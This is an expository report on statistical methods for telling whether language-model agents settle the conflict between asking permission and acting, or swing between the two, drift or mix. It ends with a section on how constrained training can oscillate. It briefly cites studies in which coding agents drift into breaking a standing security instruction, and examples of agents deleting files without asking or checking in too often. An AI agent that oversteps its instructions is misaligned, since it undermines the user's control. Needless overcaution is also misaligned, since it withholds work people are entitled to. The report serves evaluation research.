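# Measuring whether AI agents resolve competing drives or swing between them over time

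## What it means to resolve a conflict or to swing between its sides

A language model is a program that continues a text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop by software that lets it take actions, such as opening files, running commands, sending email or buying things. People give these agents tasks that require many successive decisions and often involve two reasonable but conflicting aims. For example, a programmer who asks an agent to clean up a code base wants it to finish without bothering them, but also wants to be told before it deletes anything valuable. The agent may reconcile these aims with a consistent policy, or it may favor one and then the other when nothing in the task explains the change. An average over the whole task can look the same in both cases, because an agent that asks permission at half of its decisions may have picked the right half or a random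 half.

Below, a step is one decision the agent makes within a task. A run is one attempt at the task, from the first step to the last.

### How an agent's own actions come back to it

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses a typical agent loop, described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026). The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints a file. If it requests a tool, the software runs the command, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of these calls. The turn ends when the model writes to the user, so asking a question normally stops the work until somebody replies.

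Each new prompt in Codex begins with the old one, word for word, so at step 15 the model reads what it did at steps 1 to 14. Because Codex sends the full history with every request and relies on no stored session, earlier steps can affect the next decision only through the text of the prompt and the state in which they left the files. The exception is that once a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process Bolin calls compaction. A change in the agent's behaviour just after that point may come from the replacement rather than from the task.

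An agent's early choices can influence its later ones because it rereads them before choosing again. An agent that has acted nine times without asking has nine examples of doing so in its text when it makes its tenth choice, and because it works by continuing text, it may well continue the pattern. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, observed this tendency, called self-imitation, in experiments on long tasks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, gave the assistant's earlier messages no authority and said the model should not let them influence its reading of higher-level principles. This described intended behavior, and earlier messages could still influence the model in practice.

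### Why asking and acting conflict

Here, caution means asking, checking or declining, and initiative means going ahead without asking. Both can go wrong in obvious ways. OpenAI gave an example of misplaced initiative in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, OpenAI wanted the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask where appropriate, and take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

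An agent can also ask too many questions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models, lists checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the habits that make a model annoying and less useful. Its list of things a model should not do includes taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when asked to. An agent that treats every step alike will either check in too often or take harmful actions, because reading a file and wiping a directory need different levels of caution.

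Developers settle part of the conflict outside the model. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, can by default read and analyse files freely but must get a person's approval before it modifies code or systems. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. This complicates measurement, because if the surrounding software makes the agent ask before each edit, a record of many questions is weak evidence of the model's own tendencies.

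### Five agents that ask half of the time

Suppose a coding agent faces 20 steps in a run, ten risky and ten safe, in shuffled order. At each step it must either ask or act. Five different agents could all ask at half of their steps.

The *risk-tracking agent* asks at every risky step and acts at the rest. The *alternating agent* switches between asking and acting at every step, regardless of what the step contains. The *ten-and-ten agent* asks at the first ten steps and acts at the last ten. The *coin-tossing agent* chooses at random whether to ask or act at each step. The *all-or-none agent* asks at every step in half of its runs and acts at every step in the other half.

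| Agent | Questions in one run | Switches in one run | Risky steps taken without asking | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-tracking | 10 | 10 on average | 0 | Resolution |
| Alternating | 10 | 19 | 5 on average | Oscillation |
| Ten-and-ten | 10 | 1 | 5 on average | Drift |
| Coin-tossing | 10 on average | 9.5 on average | 5 on average | Oscillation without a rhythm |
| All-or-none | 20 or 0 | 0 | 0 or 10 | Mixture |

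*Resolution* is a stable way of settling the conflict. It can be a fixed priority, such as OpenAI's narrow instruction that the model should default to inaction when two of its most basic rules conflict. It can be a compromise, as when an agent does the reversible part of a job and asks about the rest. Or it can be a rule about which aim wins in which circumstances, like the risk-tracking agent's. Such a rule may be unwritten. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer trained judgment to strict rules because judgment adapts to cases nobody foresaw, but they concede that it makes the model somewhat less predictable and harder to evaluate. An observer who has missed what the agent responds to may then mistake a steady resolution for erratic behavior.

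*Oscillation* is repeated switching between two aims within one run that changes in the task do not explain. The definition excludes switches that the task explains because a good agent changes its behaviour when the risk changes. With the risky steps in random order, the risk-tracking agent switches about ten times per run, slightly more often than the coin-tossing agent, but it is the only one of the five that does the job properly. Counting switches without looking at the steps would fail to separate the best agent from the worst.

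The coin-tossing agent fits the definition of oscillation, although it switches only by chance and choosing one side doesn't make it more likely to choose the other next. In nearly three out of four runs, it asks between eight and twelve times, which is close enough to half to look like a balance.

*Drift* is a gradual or sudden move towards one aim during a run, without a return. The ten-and-ten agent drifts suddenly. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of drift in coding agents. The agents received twelve tasks in shuffled order, with a standing instruction to favour speed by skipping a repeated security check, while comments planted in the code argued for security. Across ten runs, GPT-5 mini's rate of breaking the instruction rose to 100 per cent by the ninth step. Shuffling rules out task order as the cause,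 but it does not isolate the effect of the agent's own history, because the planted arguments also accumulated in the context as the run went on.

A *mixture* is a model that follows one consistent ordering of aims in some samples and another in others, so that the pooled choices look inconsistent. The all-or-none agent looks undecided only when an analyst pools its runs, because its choices within any single run are consistent. An agent that picks at random on the first step and then repeats that choice for the other nineteen could produce the same record, which is one reason to examine the loop as well as the totals.

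A *context-dependent reversal* occurs when a change in setting or wording changes which aim the agent follows. If the risk-tracking agent stops asking before deletions because it learns that it is working on a throwaway copy of the code, the reversal is justified. It would not be justified if the agent stopped asking because someone had renamed the "confirm" tool "consult". Both reversals look the same in a table of choices, so someone has to judge whether the change in setting or wording justified the reversal.

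Statistical tests can tell the five agents apart by the order of their choices and by how those choices relate to risk.

### Hysteresis, and what a gap is good for

An agent shows *hysteresis* when it acts differently under the same present conditions depending on the conditions it came from. For example, the risk of successive steps might climb slowly from 0 to 10 and then fall back. An agent that starts asking at 7 on the way up and stops asking at 3 on the way down will act on a step of risk 5 during the climb but ask about an identical step during the descent.

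Dennis Bernstein, answering a reader in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), described a household thermostat set to 70°F that turns the furnace on at 68 and off at 72. At 70 the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the house is warming or cooling. The gap is deliberate, because with a single switching point, small changes in temperature would turn the furnace on and off repeatedly.

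Bernstein also distinguished hysteresis from delay. A system that is slow to respond reacts differently to a rising and a falling input, but the difference approaches zero as the input changes more slowly. In a hysteretic system the difference remains, because the system has more than one resting state for the same input. A test for agents could therefore hold the risk at 5 for many steps, after raising it to that level in one run and lowering it in another. An agent that is only slow to adjust will eventually behave the same way in both runs, while a hysteretic agent will continue to behave differently.

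Some research on choice uses "hysteresis" differently. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* uses it for a tendency to repeat or alternate one's own past responses, regardless of feedback. The alternating agent would be hysteretic in that sense but not under the definition above, because its choice depends on its own last move and not on the conditions it came from.

Higginson, McNamara and Houston (2016), in *Fatness and fitness*, modelled an animal that must forage to avoid starving and rest to avoid predators. If switching between the two carries no extra danger, the best policy is to forage below a single threshold of energy reserves and rest above it, so the animal "dithers" around that threshold. If switching itself exposes the animal to predators, the best policy has two thresholds, and between them the animal continues its current activity. The thresholds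 move further apart as the danger of switching grows.

Time can be the cost instead of danger. Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, simulated an animal with a deficit of food, x₁, and of water, x₂, which always moves towards whichever need has the stronger motivation, v₁ or v₂. Each motivation changes according to an equation of the form

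dv₁/dt = c₁(dx₁/dt) + c₂x₁ + c₃v₁ + c₄v₂

with a matching equation for v₂. The constant c₄ sets how far one motivation affects the other. If switching is free, the animal does best when motivation simply equals deficit, and then it alternates rapidly once the two deficits are level. If food and water lie apart, every trip is time in which the animal reduces neither deficit. The best settings that Marshall and colleagues found then always had a negative c₄, so that each motivation suppresses the other and the animal stays longer at each place. The stakes were moderate: the gap between the best and worst settings averaged a little over 12 per cent on their measure of remaining need.

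This carries over only partly to a coding agent. Each question interrupts a person, so an agent that saves up its small questions and asks them together may be showing useful persistence. But an animal can make up for hunger now by eating later, whereas an agent that deletes a directory at step 8 can't bring it back by asking a question at step 9. The defence of rapid alternation in an animal that can switch freely therefore doesn't extend to an agent that alternates between acting and asking. A gap also has a drawback, because an agent that waits for a risk of 7 before it asks has already acted at 5 and 6.

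Mice that are both hungry and thirsty switch between food and water in a way that none of the five agents does. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave such mice repeated free choices between food and water from two equally close spouts. The 15 mice chose in long bouts, with sudden switches at unpredictable moments. The previous choice predicted the next one better than the balance of needs did, and when the needs were roughly equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. This behaviour matched none of the three patterns the researchers considered: satisfying one need completely before the other, evening up the needs and then alternating regularly, and choosing at random.

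An agent with a repeat rate of exactly 90 per cent would be hard to classify from one run. In about two in five runs of 20 steps, it would switch once or not at all, and those runs would look like drift or like one half of a mixture.

### What the word "drive" assumes

A *drive* is a tendency that an observer infers from an agent's choices, such as caution or initiative. Calling a tendency a drive does not imply that the agent has feelings. Even for mice, Richman and colleagues defined thirst without referring to feelings, as the amount of water the animal would go on to collect from a given moment until it had had enough. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (Prescott, Montes González and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot built to imitate a foraging rat. The robot's drives are two numbers "loosely analogous to hunger and fear". The hunger number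 rises with time and falls when the robot delivers a cylinder that stands for food. The fear number falls as the robot spends time in its arena.

The word also doesn't imply a separate part inside the model for each tendency. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to the mechanism that produces it. Marshall and colleagues point out that two older models of animal choice, one based on feedback within each motivation and the other on inhibition between them, produce patterns so similar that observers can hardly tell them apart. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* proposes that fruit flies alternate between activities because their actions satisfy competing drives, but drives that fade at different speeds, or different thresholds of arousal for each activity, would also explain the alternation.

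The risk-tracking agent may not even have two competing drives. It could use a single estimate of danger and a single cut-off, asking when the estimate is above the cut-off and acting when it is below. An observer could still describe caution as winning at some steps and initiative at others, and that description would predict the agent's choices perfectly well.

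## How to tell the patterns apart in a record of actions

An analyst usually has only a record of an agent's choices, which shows whether the agent asked or acted at each step, how risky the step was, and which run it belonged to. Scoring each act as 1 and each question as 0 turns a run into a string of digits. All five agents average one half, so separating them requires looking at how the digits vary with risk, what order they come in, and how much they differ between runs.

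The comparison with risk should come first. If an agent scattered ten questions at random over 20 steps, four, five or six of them would land on risky steps about 82 per cent of the time. All ten would land on risky steps, as the risk-tracking agent's did, once in 184,756 tries. The risk of each step has to be rated before anyone looks at what the agent did, since an analyst who rates a step as risky because the agent asked about it will find good judgment in any record.

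### Counting unbroken stretches

The simplest test of order counts unbroken stretches of the same choice. The sequence ask, ask, act, ask contains three. (Statisticians call a stretch a run and the method the runs test, but here a run is still a whole attempt at a task.) If an agent makes m questions and n acts in random order, the expected number of stretches is

E = 1 + 2mn/(m + n)

and the variance is (E − 1)(E − 2)/(m + n − 1). With ten questions and ten acts, chance predicts 11 stretches, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The alternating agent makes 20 and the ten-and-ten agent makes 2, each about four standard deviations from 11. Of the 184,756 possible orders, only two contain 20 stretches and only two contain 2.

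A count near 11 is harder to interpret because the risk-tracking and coin-tossing agents both average about that many. The count also doesn't detect slower regular patterns. An agent that alternates between asking twice and acting twice throughout the record makes ten stretches, about as many as the coin-tossing agent averages.

Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Runs Test* recommends treating the count of stretches as normally distributed when there are at least ten observations of each kind. A 20-step record split evenly just meets that requirement. Exact tables exist for lopsided records, but they can't make up for a lack of information in the record. If an agent asks three times in 20 steps, for example, the record can have at most seven stretches, with each question standing alone between acts. A random order produces seven stretches 49 per cent of the time, so no count from such a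 record could reveal oscillation.

### Correlation between neighbouring steps

Neighbouring-step correlation measures whether a choice resembles the one before it. The analyst subtracts the run's average from each digit to get its deviation, multiplies each deviation by the next, adds up the products and divides the total by the sum of the squared deviations. In a run with ten acts and ten questions, every deviation is +0.5 or −0.5, so the squares add up to 5. The alternating agent has 19 neighbouring pairs, all opposite, which gives 19 × (−0.25)/5 = −0.95. The ten-and-ten agent has 18 matching pairs and one opposite pair, which gives +0.85.

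For a run split ten and ten, the correlation is always (21 − 2S)/20, where S is the number of stretches. Because the stretch count determines the correlation, an analyst who reports both as separate signs of alternation counts the same evidence twice.

Correlation becomes more useful when measured between steps further apart. For the agent that asks twice and acts twice, the correlation is only 0.05 between neighbouring steps but −0.90 between steps two apart. Checking distances of up to about five steps would catch most short rhythms, but it would also create five chances for a false alarm.

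Short runs also bias the correlation between consecutive choices downward. If an agent chooses by coin toss, the correlation averages −0.05 over 20 steps and −0.2 over five, because the analyst measures each choice against an average that includes it. A slightly negative correlation in a short run is therefore not evidence that the agent is alternating.

### Variance within and between runs

Neither measure of order works for the all-or-none agent, because each of its runs is a single stretch and the correlation is undefined. A mixture shows up instead in how much the averages vary between runs. The all-or-none agent's run averages are 0 or 1, equally often, so their variance is 0.25, the largest possible. The coin-tossing agent's run averages vary only by chance, and their variance is 0.25/20 = 0.0125.

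| Agent | Stretches in a run | Neighbouring-step correlation | Variance of run averages | Questions on risky steps, minus questions on safe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-tracking | 11 on average | −0.05 on average | 0 | 10 |
| Alternating | 20 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 on average |
| Ten-and-ten | 2 | +0.85 | 0 | 0 on average |
| Coin-tossing | 10.5 on average | −0.05 on average | 0.0125 | 0 on average |
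| All-or-none | 1 | Undefined | 0.25 | 0 |

No single column distinguishes all five agents. For example, the alternating agent and the ten-and-ten agent have the same variance of run averages, because an average doesn't depend on the order of the actions.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) splits variance in this way to study how reliably agents answer questions. It uses the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between groups divided by the sum of the variance between and within groups. Each group was an agent's attempts at one question, with 64 attempts for most questions. On the hardest level of GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks with tools, a GPT-4o agent had an intraclass correlation of 0.304, so about 70 per cent of the variation came from the agent succeeding on some attempts at a question and failing on others. For GPT-5, the correlation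 was 0.629.

If the measure were applied to caution, with each run treated as a group of steps, it would be 1 for the all-or-none agent and 0 for the coin tosser. Mustahsan and colleagues estimate the variance between groups directly from the group averages, which vary partly by chance. The effect of chance is small with 64 trials, but with runs of 20 steps it would give the coin tosser about 0.05 instead of 0, so an analyst should subtract the variance expected from chance.

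Real models can come close to the all-or-none pattern. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports on a game in which two options, X and Y, paid out equally often, so an even split was the natural benchmark. People chose X 49 per cent of the time, with a spread of 18 points. Gemini 2.5 chose X 61 per cent of the time with a spread of 44 points on its least random setting, and 50 per cent of the time with a spread of 36 points on its most random. Tossing a coin for each of 100 rounds would give a spread of 5 points. The models almost always began with X, and early wins then locked many runs into one option. The 50 per cent average therefore came largely from runs that leaned heavily towards either X or Y.

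### A regression on risk, the previous action and time

A regression can weigh several influences together. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models* describes the form that economists commonly use for repeated yes-or-no outcomes, which includes each individual's previous response and a separate constant for each individual. With runs in place of people, and with risk and time added, the equation for an agent becomes

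log(pₜ/(1 − pₜ)) = a + b·riskₜ + c·actₜ₋₁ + d·t + u

Here pₜ is the probability that the agent acts at step t, and the left side is the log odds of acting. The term riskₜ is 1 for a risky step and 0 for a safe one, and actₜ₋₁ is 1 if the agent acted at the previous step.

The constant a sets the agent's general readiness to act. The coefficient b measures how much risk holds it back, and a large negative b indicates a risk-tracking agent. A positive c means that acting once makes acting again more likely at the same risk and the same point in the run, while a negative c means alternation. If c is 2 and the agent would act half the time after asking a question, it would act 88 per cent of the time after acting. The coefficient d measures drift. If d is 0.1 per step, the odds of acting grow almost sevenfold between step 1 and step 20. The term u varies between runs but not within them, so a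 wide spread in u suggests a mixture.

More than one of these terms can explain the same record. In the ten-and-ten agent's run, "do what you did last time" and "ask early, act late" predict the same action at every step except step 11. More runs help if the switch comes at different steps, since a switch at step 4 in one run and step 16 in another is evidence against time as the cause. If the agent switches at step 11 in every run, time is a more likely cause.

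The equation also doesn't measure whether the agent's response to risk weakens over time. An agent might begin by asking at exactly the risky steps and end by asking at random ones. It would act half of the time throughout, so d would be zero even though it had stopped asking based on risk. To measure this change, the analyst needs to add a term that multiplies risk by time.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a version of this regression to language models. It adds a bias towards or away from the previous action to a model of how much the agent values each option. It also fits a lapse rate, the probability that a choice depends on neither those values nor the history. The coin tosser would have a lapse rate of 1, while the alternating agent would have a lapse rate of 0 and a strong bias away from its previous action.

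### When the previous action only seems to matter

If an analyst leaves u out of the equation, a mixture will look like persistence. In the all-or-none agent's pooled record, every choice matches the one before it, so c appears very large. But the agent may have settled its policy at the start, from some detail of the prompt, without its last action influencing the next. *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Processes and Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2025) separates true dynamics, caused by dependence on the previous state, from spurious dynamics, caused by lasting differences that nobody recorded. The distinction goes back to work by the economist James Heckman around 1980.

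The error can be large. *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) examined whether people worked more than 1,000 hours a year between 2007 and 2010. Ignoring lasting differences in people's tendency to work roughly doubled the apparent effect of one year's employment on the next year's.

Counting stretches separately in each run avoids this problem, because the expected count comes from that run's own totals. Estimating a separate constant for each run also works when runs are long, but short runs give poor estimates of these constants, and the errors affect the estimate of c.

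Even a sound estimate of c does not identify the cause. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) discusses a test of whether the order of a person's choices under the same conditions matters. If it does, the test does not show which of three explanations is correct: one choice may have influenced the next, some unrecorded influence may have persisted between choices, or the person may have changed.

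Economists studying people usually have to stop there, but a researcher studying a language-model agent can edit the history and run the step again. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) did this with agents choosing which candidates to test next. The experimenters removed the list of earlier candidates from the prompt but let the agent keep using that data through a statistical tool. Agents with the list stayed close to options already tried, while agents without it explored uncertain options about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard statistical method for balancing exploration against known rewards. Staying close improved performance on some datasets and hurt it on others.

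This experiment gives stronger evidence than a regression coefficient because the experimenters directly changed the suspected cause. But the list they deleted held results as well as past choices, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of self-imitation. A cleaner test of caution would keep every fact about the files and change only whether the agent had previously asked or acted.

### Inferring hidden periods of caution and initiative

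An agent might also go through periods of caution and periods of initiative, with some noise in each. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model for records like that. In this model, the agent is in one of a few unobserved states at each step, its probability of asking depends on the state, and it moves between states with fixed probabilities. Fitting the model means finding the probabilities that make the observed record most likely, then working out which state the agent was probably in at each step.

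Suppose an agent asks at 90 per cent of steps in its cautious state and acts at 90 per cent in its initiative state, and either state continues to the next step with probability 0.9. A single act in a long series of questions could be noise within the cautious state, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, or a switch to the initiative state and back, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Noise is nine times as likely for a single act, the two explanations are equally likely for two acts in a row, and a switch is nine times as likely for three. With these probabilities, the model therefore classifies a single act as noise and a run of three or more as a change of state.

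An agent's behavior after one stray act during a cautious period can help distinguish hidden periods from repetition of the last action. An agent in a hidden cautious state should go back to asking at its usual rate, while an agent that imitates its last action should be more likely than usual to act again.

Each state in such a model can have its own regression. *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators* (2024) describes a model of this kind that neuroscientists use for mice, with three states and four inputs: the stimulus, a constant bias, the previous choice, and a tendency to stay after winning and switch after losing. The paper reports 21 free parameters, or 18 because each state's chances of staying or leaving must add up to one. A 20-step run has about as many choices as the model has parameters and, if periods last ten steps on average,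 only about two switches, so an analyst would need many runs or much longer ones.

The greater danger is that the model finds states that don't exist. Li and Bolker (2017), in *Incorporating periodic variability in hidden Markov models for animal movement*, simulated animals that switched between exactly two modes of movement at rates that depended on the time of day. A fitted model that included the time of day recovered two states in all 100 simulations, but one that left it out did so in fewer than half and often found as many as five. In simulations where time of day played no part, adding errors to the animals' recorded positions also led the analysis to choose three states instead of two about 75 per cent of the time.

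The same error can occur with a coding agent that spends its first hour reading files and its second deploying software. If the agent decides whether to ask permission based on risk, it will act freely in the first hour and ask constantly in the second. If nobody recorded the risk, a hidden-state model will classify the record as a period of initiative followed by a period of caution, even though the agent followed one rule throughout.

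Analysts choose the number of states with formulas that penalise complexity, but a large dataset can overwhelm the penalty and lead them to choose too many, as Li and Bolker explain. For thousands of hourly positions from Florida panthers, the formulas selected six or more states when the models left out the time of day. Including it reduced the number to four or five, still more than Li and Bolker could interpret. *Hidden Markov models identify major movement modes in accelerometer and magnetometer data*, a study of albatrosses, repeats the advice to start with fewer than four states and to judge them by what the model leaves unexplained and by knowledge of the animal.

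A recent extension lets recorded factors change the probability of a switch. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* used data from 123 mice to fit one regression to choices within each state and another to switches between states. Past choices, the side of the stimulus and rewards all helped predict the switches, and the extended model predicted held-out data better than one with fixed switching probabilities. For an agent, a switch that rising risk predicts would count as a response to the task. Switches that risk, errors and user messages don't predict would be better candidates for oscillation.

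A hidden state is only a summary of behaviour. But in an agent like Codex, a lasting "cautious state" has to correspond to something in the prompt or the files, so the analyst can look for it there.

### Errors that the statistics cannot repair

Published results often show the average over runs at each step, which can hide differences between runs. Saebo and colleagues ran Grok Code Fast 1 ten times in the test that set efficiency against security. One run broke the instruction at all twelve steps and the other nine never did. The average is therefore 10 per cent at every step, which suggests an agent that slips occasionally. But an agent with an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking the instruction at each step would break it at all twelve in only about one in a trillion runs.

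A smooth upward curve is ambiguous too, because the average climbs gradually whether each run shifts slowly from asking to acting or switches suddenly at a different step. Plotting the individual runs, or the share that have not yet switched, would show which happened. Averages can also mislead in comparisons with people. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found human-like biases in overall choice rates, but trial-to-trial behaviour that differed greatly from people's.

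Steps from one run also do not count as separate evidence when they depend on each other. Ten runs of 20 steps give 200 choices, and if those were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 0.035. For the all-or-none agent it is 0.16, because the 200 steps contain only ten decisions. For the same reason, Mustahsan and colleagues estimate variance from the average for each task, not from pooled trials. The equivalent here is to treat each run as one unit, for instance by resampling whole runs to compute a margin of error.

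The method used to label actions can also affect which pattern appears. Saebo and colleagues labelled most actions by searching the code for fixed patterns, then used another language model as a judge to find violations that the agent had explicitly planned. The two methods disagreed in some conditions. When agents were instructed to write passwords directly into the code, with no planted arguments against it, the pattern search found violations rising over time for two models, but the judge did not. The agents may have failed to follow the instruction by mistake, in which case the apparent drift would be a loss of competence, not a change of priority.

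A few wrong labels can change the verdict. If an analyst mislabels one step in the middle of the ten-and-ten agent's questions and one in the middle of its acts, its 2 stretches become 6 and its correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.45. Missing labels can also change the verdict. Saebo and colleagues reasonably left refusals unlabelled, since a refusal doesn't reveal how the agent would have written the code. But if an analyst deletes a refusal and closes the gap, the choices on either side look consecutive, which creates a false repetition in an alternating record.

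Rare behaviour is easy to miss in a small number of runs. If an agent behaves differently in one run out of ten on average, a set of ten runs has a 35 per cent chance of missing it. It takes 29 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Mustahsan and colleagues reached similar numbers with a different method. Their reliability estimates settled after 8 to 16 trials on structured tasks and needed at least 32 on complex ones. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used at least 30 samples per question to measure how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency.

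Mustahsan and colleagues also advise dividing a fixed number of trials among many tasks, with a few trials each, because that gives the most precise average. With 400 trials and typical variances, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. That design suits a leaderboard, but a study of mixtures needs many trials per task, because four runs of a task give little evidence of whether the agent has two ways of handling it.

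### A benchmark with labelled oscillations

Researchers could check these methods against labelled examples, and one dataset comes close to providing them. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TANGLE, a benchmark for assistants that remember facts about their users. Of its 541 cases, 193 involve a preference that depends on context, 121 involve behaviour that oscillates, and 227 involve sources that disagree. A user who writes formally to a supervisor and casually to friends belongs in the first group, and one who repeatedly adopts and abandons an exercise routine belongs in the second.

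The agents only read about the oscillations, which belong to 40 invented users. A language model received the type of conflict first and wrote six to eight short conflicting memories to fit it, so the labels reflect the design of each case and were not inferred from a sequence of actions. The records are also very short for a test of order. A random ordering of eight choices, four of each kind, would alternate strictly 2 times in 70.

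The benchmark uses "oscillation" more broadly than this report does. In 20 of its 121 cases, the user changes approach when some measurement crosses a threshold, which is a resolution because the user is following a rule about circumstances. In another 16, the user starts intensely and then fades, which looks more like drift unless the user starts again.

Yang and colleagues scored five language models out of 20 on how well they handled each type of conflict when given all the memories. One of the two judging models gave averages of 14.8 for context, 11.9 for disagreeing sources and 10.8 for oscillation, and the other ranked the types in the same order. On oscillating cases the models described the history accurately, averaging about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, but they averaged about 1 or less for expressing suitable uncertainty and for asking useful questions. A model could report that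 a user had dropped a routine several times and then recommend it as though it would last. The gap between types is only weak evidence that oscillation is inherently harder to reason about, because the questions about context hid one specific fact, whereas those about oscillation were open-ended.

In one study, memory software extracted the facts from long conversations. The best of four systems preserved the full conflict in 91.7 per cent of cases and the worst in 46.2 per cent. The software often kept the topic but lost the sequence. An analyst who looks for oscillation in summaries of an agent's work instead of the original log risks losing the sequence too.

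### A proposed order of work

None of the studies above applied these tests together to an agent's caution and initiative, so this design is a proposal. A study could use at least 30 runs of 40 or more steps, with risky and safe steps shuffled and rated in advance. Before testing a real agent, the researchers would simulate the five artificial agents with 5 to 10 per cent of the labels wrong and check how often they identified each pattern correctly with their analysis.

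They would then compare the real agent's questions with the risk, split the variance into within-run and between-run parts, and examine the order of choices in each run separately. Next, they would fit the regression, holding back whole runs to test its predictions. A hidden-state model would be worth using only if it predicted those held-back runs better than the regression did.

If the previous action still seemed to matter, the researchers could stop a run at step 15 and make two copies of its history, with the same files and the same next step. In one copy, the agent would have asked for approval at each of the last five steps and received it. In the other, it would have gone ahead without asking. Sampling the next choice 30 times from each copy would clearly reveal a difference between 50 and 88 per cent, but a difference between 50 and 60 per cent would usually look like chance. The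 approvals would also unavoidably tell the agent something about what the user wants. A third copy, in which the user grants permission in advance and the agent then acts without asking, would help to separate the effect of permission from the effect of the agent's own earlier behaviour.

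## Theory: why training on two objectives can circle or tip to one side

Tests on a record of actions show what a trained agent does, but not how it came to do it. Training is one possible cause. When developers train a model on two aims at once, training can circle around the right balance without reaching it, or tip almost entirely toward one aim. These patterns resemble oscillation and drift, but they happen over hundreds or thousands of model updates, not over the steps of a task.

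### Rewards, weights and a penalty that learns

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces a response or a series of actions, and a scoring program gives the result a number called a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward behaviour more likely. Researchers call the model's way of choosing actions its policy. For language models, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer.

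Two aims need two scores. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, with weights that the developer chooses. The alternative is to maximise one score subject to a limit on the other. A developer might want a coding agent to finish as much work as possible while making, on average, at most two risky changes per run without approval. If R is the reward for finished work, C the average number of unapproved risky changes and d the limit, the algorithm trains the policy to maximise

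R − λ(C − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, sets the penalty for each unapproved change. Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so the algorithm learns it. After each round of training it adds α(C − d) to λ, where α is a small step size, and resets λ to zero if the result is negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the limit. If the price reacts too slowly, the policy breaks the limit, and if it reacts too aggressively, the policy becomes too conservative.

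### Why the policy and the penalty chase each other

Suppose α is 0.1, the penalty starts at zero, and the agent makes 5, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 unapproved changes per run in six successive rounds of training. The penalty after each round is 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. It peaks just as the agent first meets the limit of two, because it has added up every earlier excess. The high penalty keeps pushing the agent towards caution, so the agent overshoots and begins to ask about nearly everything. The penalty starts to fall only when the agent drops below the limit, and it keeps falling until the agent becomes too bold again.

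Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use a much simpler problem to explain the chase. In its smallest version there are two numbers, x and y. One learner adjusts x to raise the product xy, and the other adjusts y to lower it. For the coding agent, x could be how far its unapproved changes are above the limit, and y how far the penalty is below the level that would hold the agent there. The balance is at x = 0 and y = 0. Each update is

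xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + αyₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − αxₜ

When the penalty is too low, x grows, and when x is above zero, the penalty rises. Squaring and adding the two lines gives

xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + α²)(xₜ² + yₜ²)

so every update moves the point further from the balance. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 0.5 per cent, and the point turns by about 5.7 degrees. A full circle takes about 63 updates and ends about 37 per cent wider than it began.

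| Update | Unapproved changes, relative to the limit | Penalty, relative to the right level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | +1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 |
| 63 | +1.37 | −0.01 |

At updates 16 and 47 the agent is very close to its limit, but the penalty is far from its correct value, so the agent moves past the limit. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. With a step size of 0.01, each circle takes about 628 updates and ends 3 per cent wider than it began.

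Real training doesn't have to spiral outward. In this example, the score changes at a constant rate as x changes. In most real problems, the gain from further change shrinks, and this curvature damps the motion as friction would. The example shows only that the usual update rule doesn't guarantee that training will settle.

### Why the average can settle when the model does not

Over the 63 updates of that circle, x averages −0.001 and the penalty averages 0.06 below its right level. Both figures are close to zero because the high and low halves of the circle nearly cancel, even though the point finishes further out than it started.

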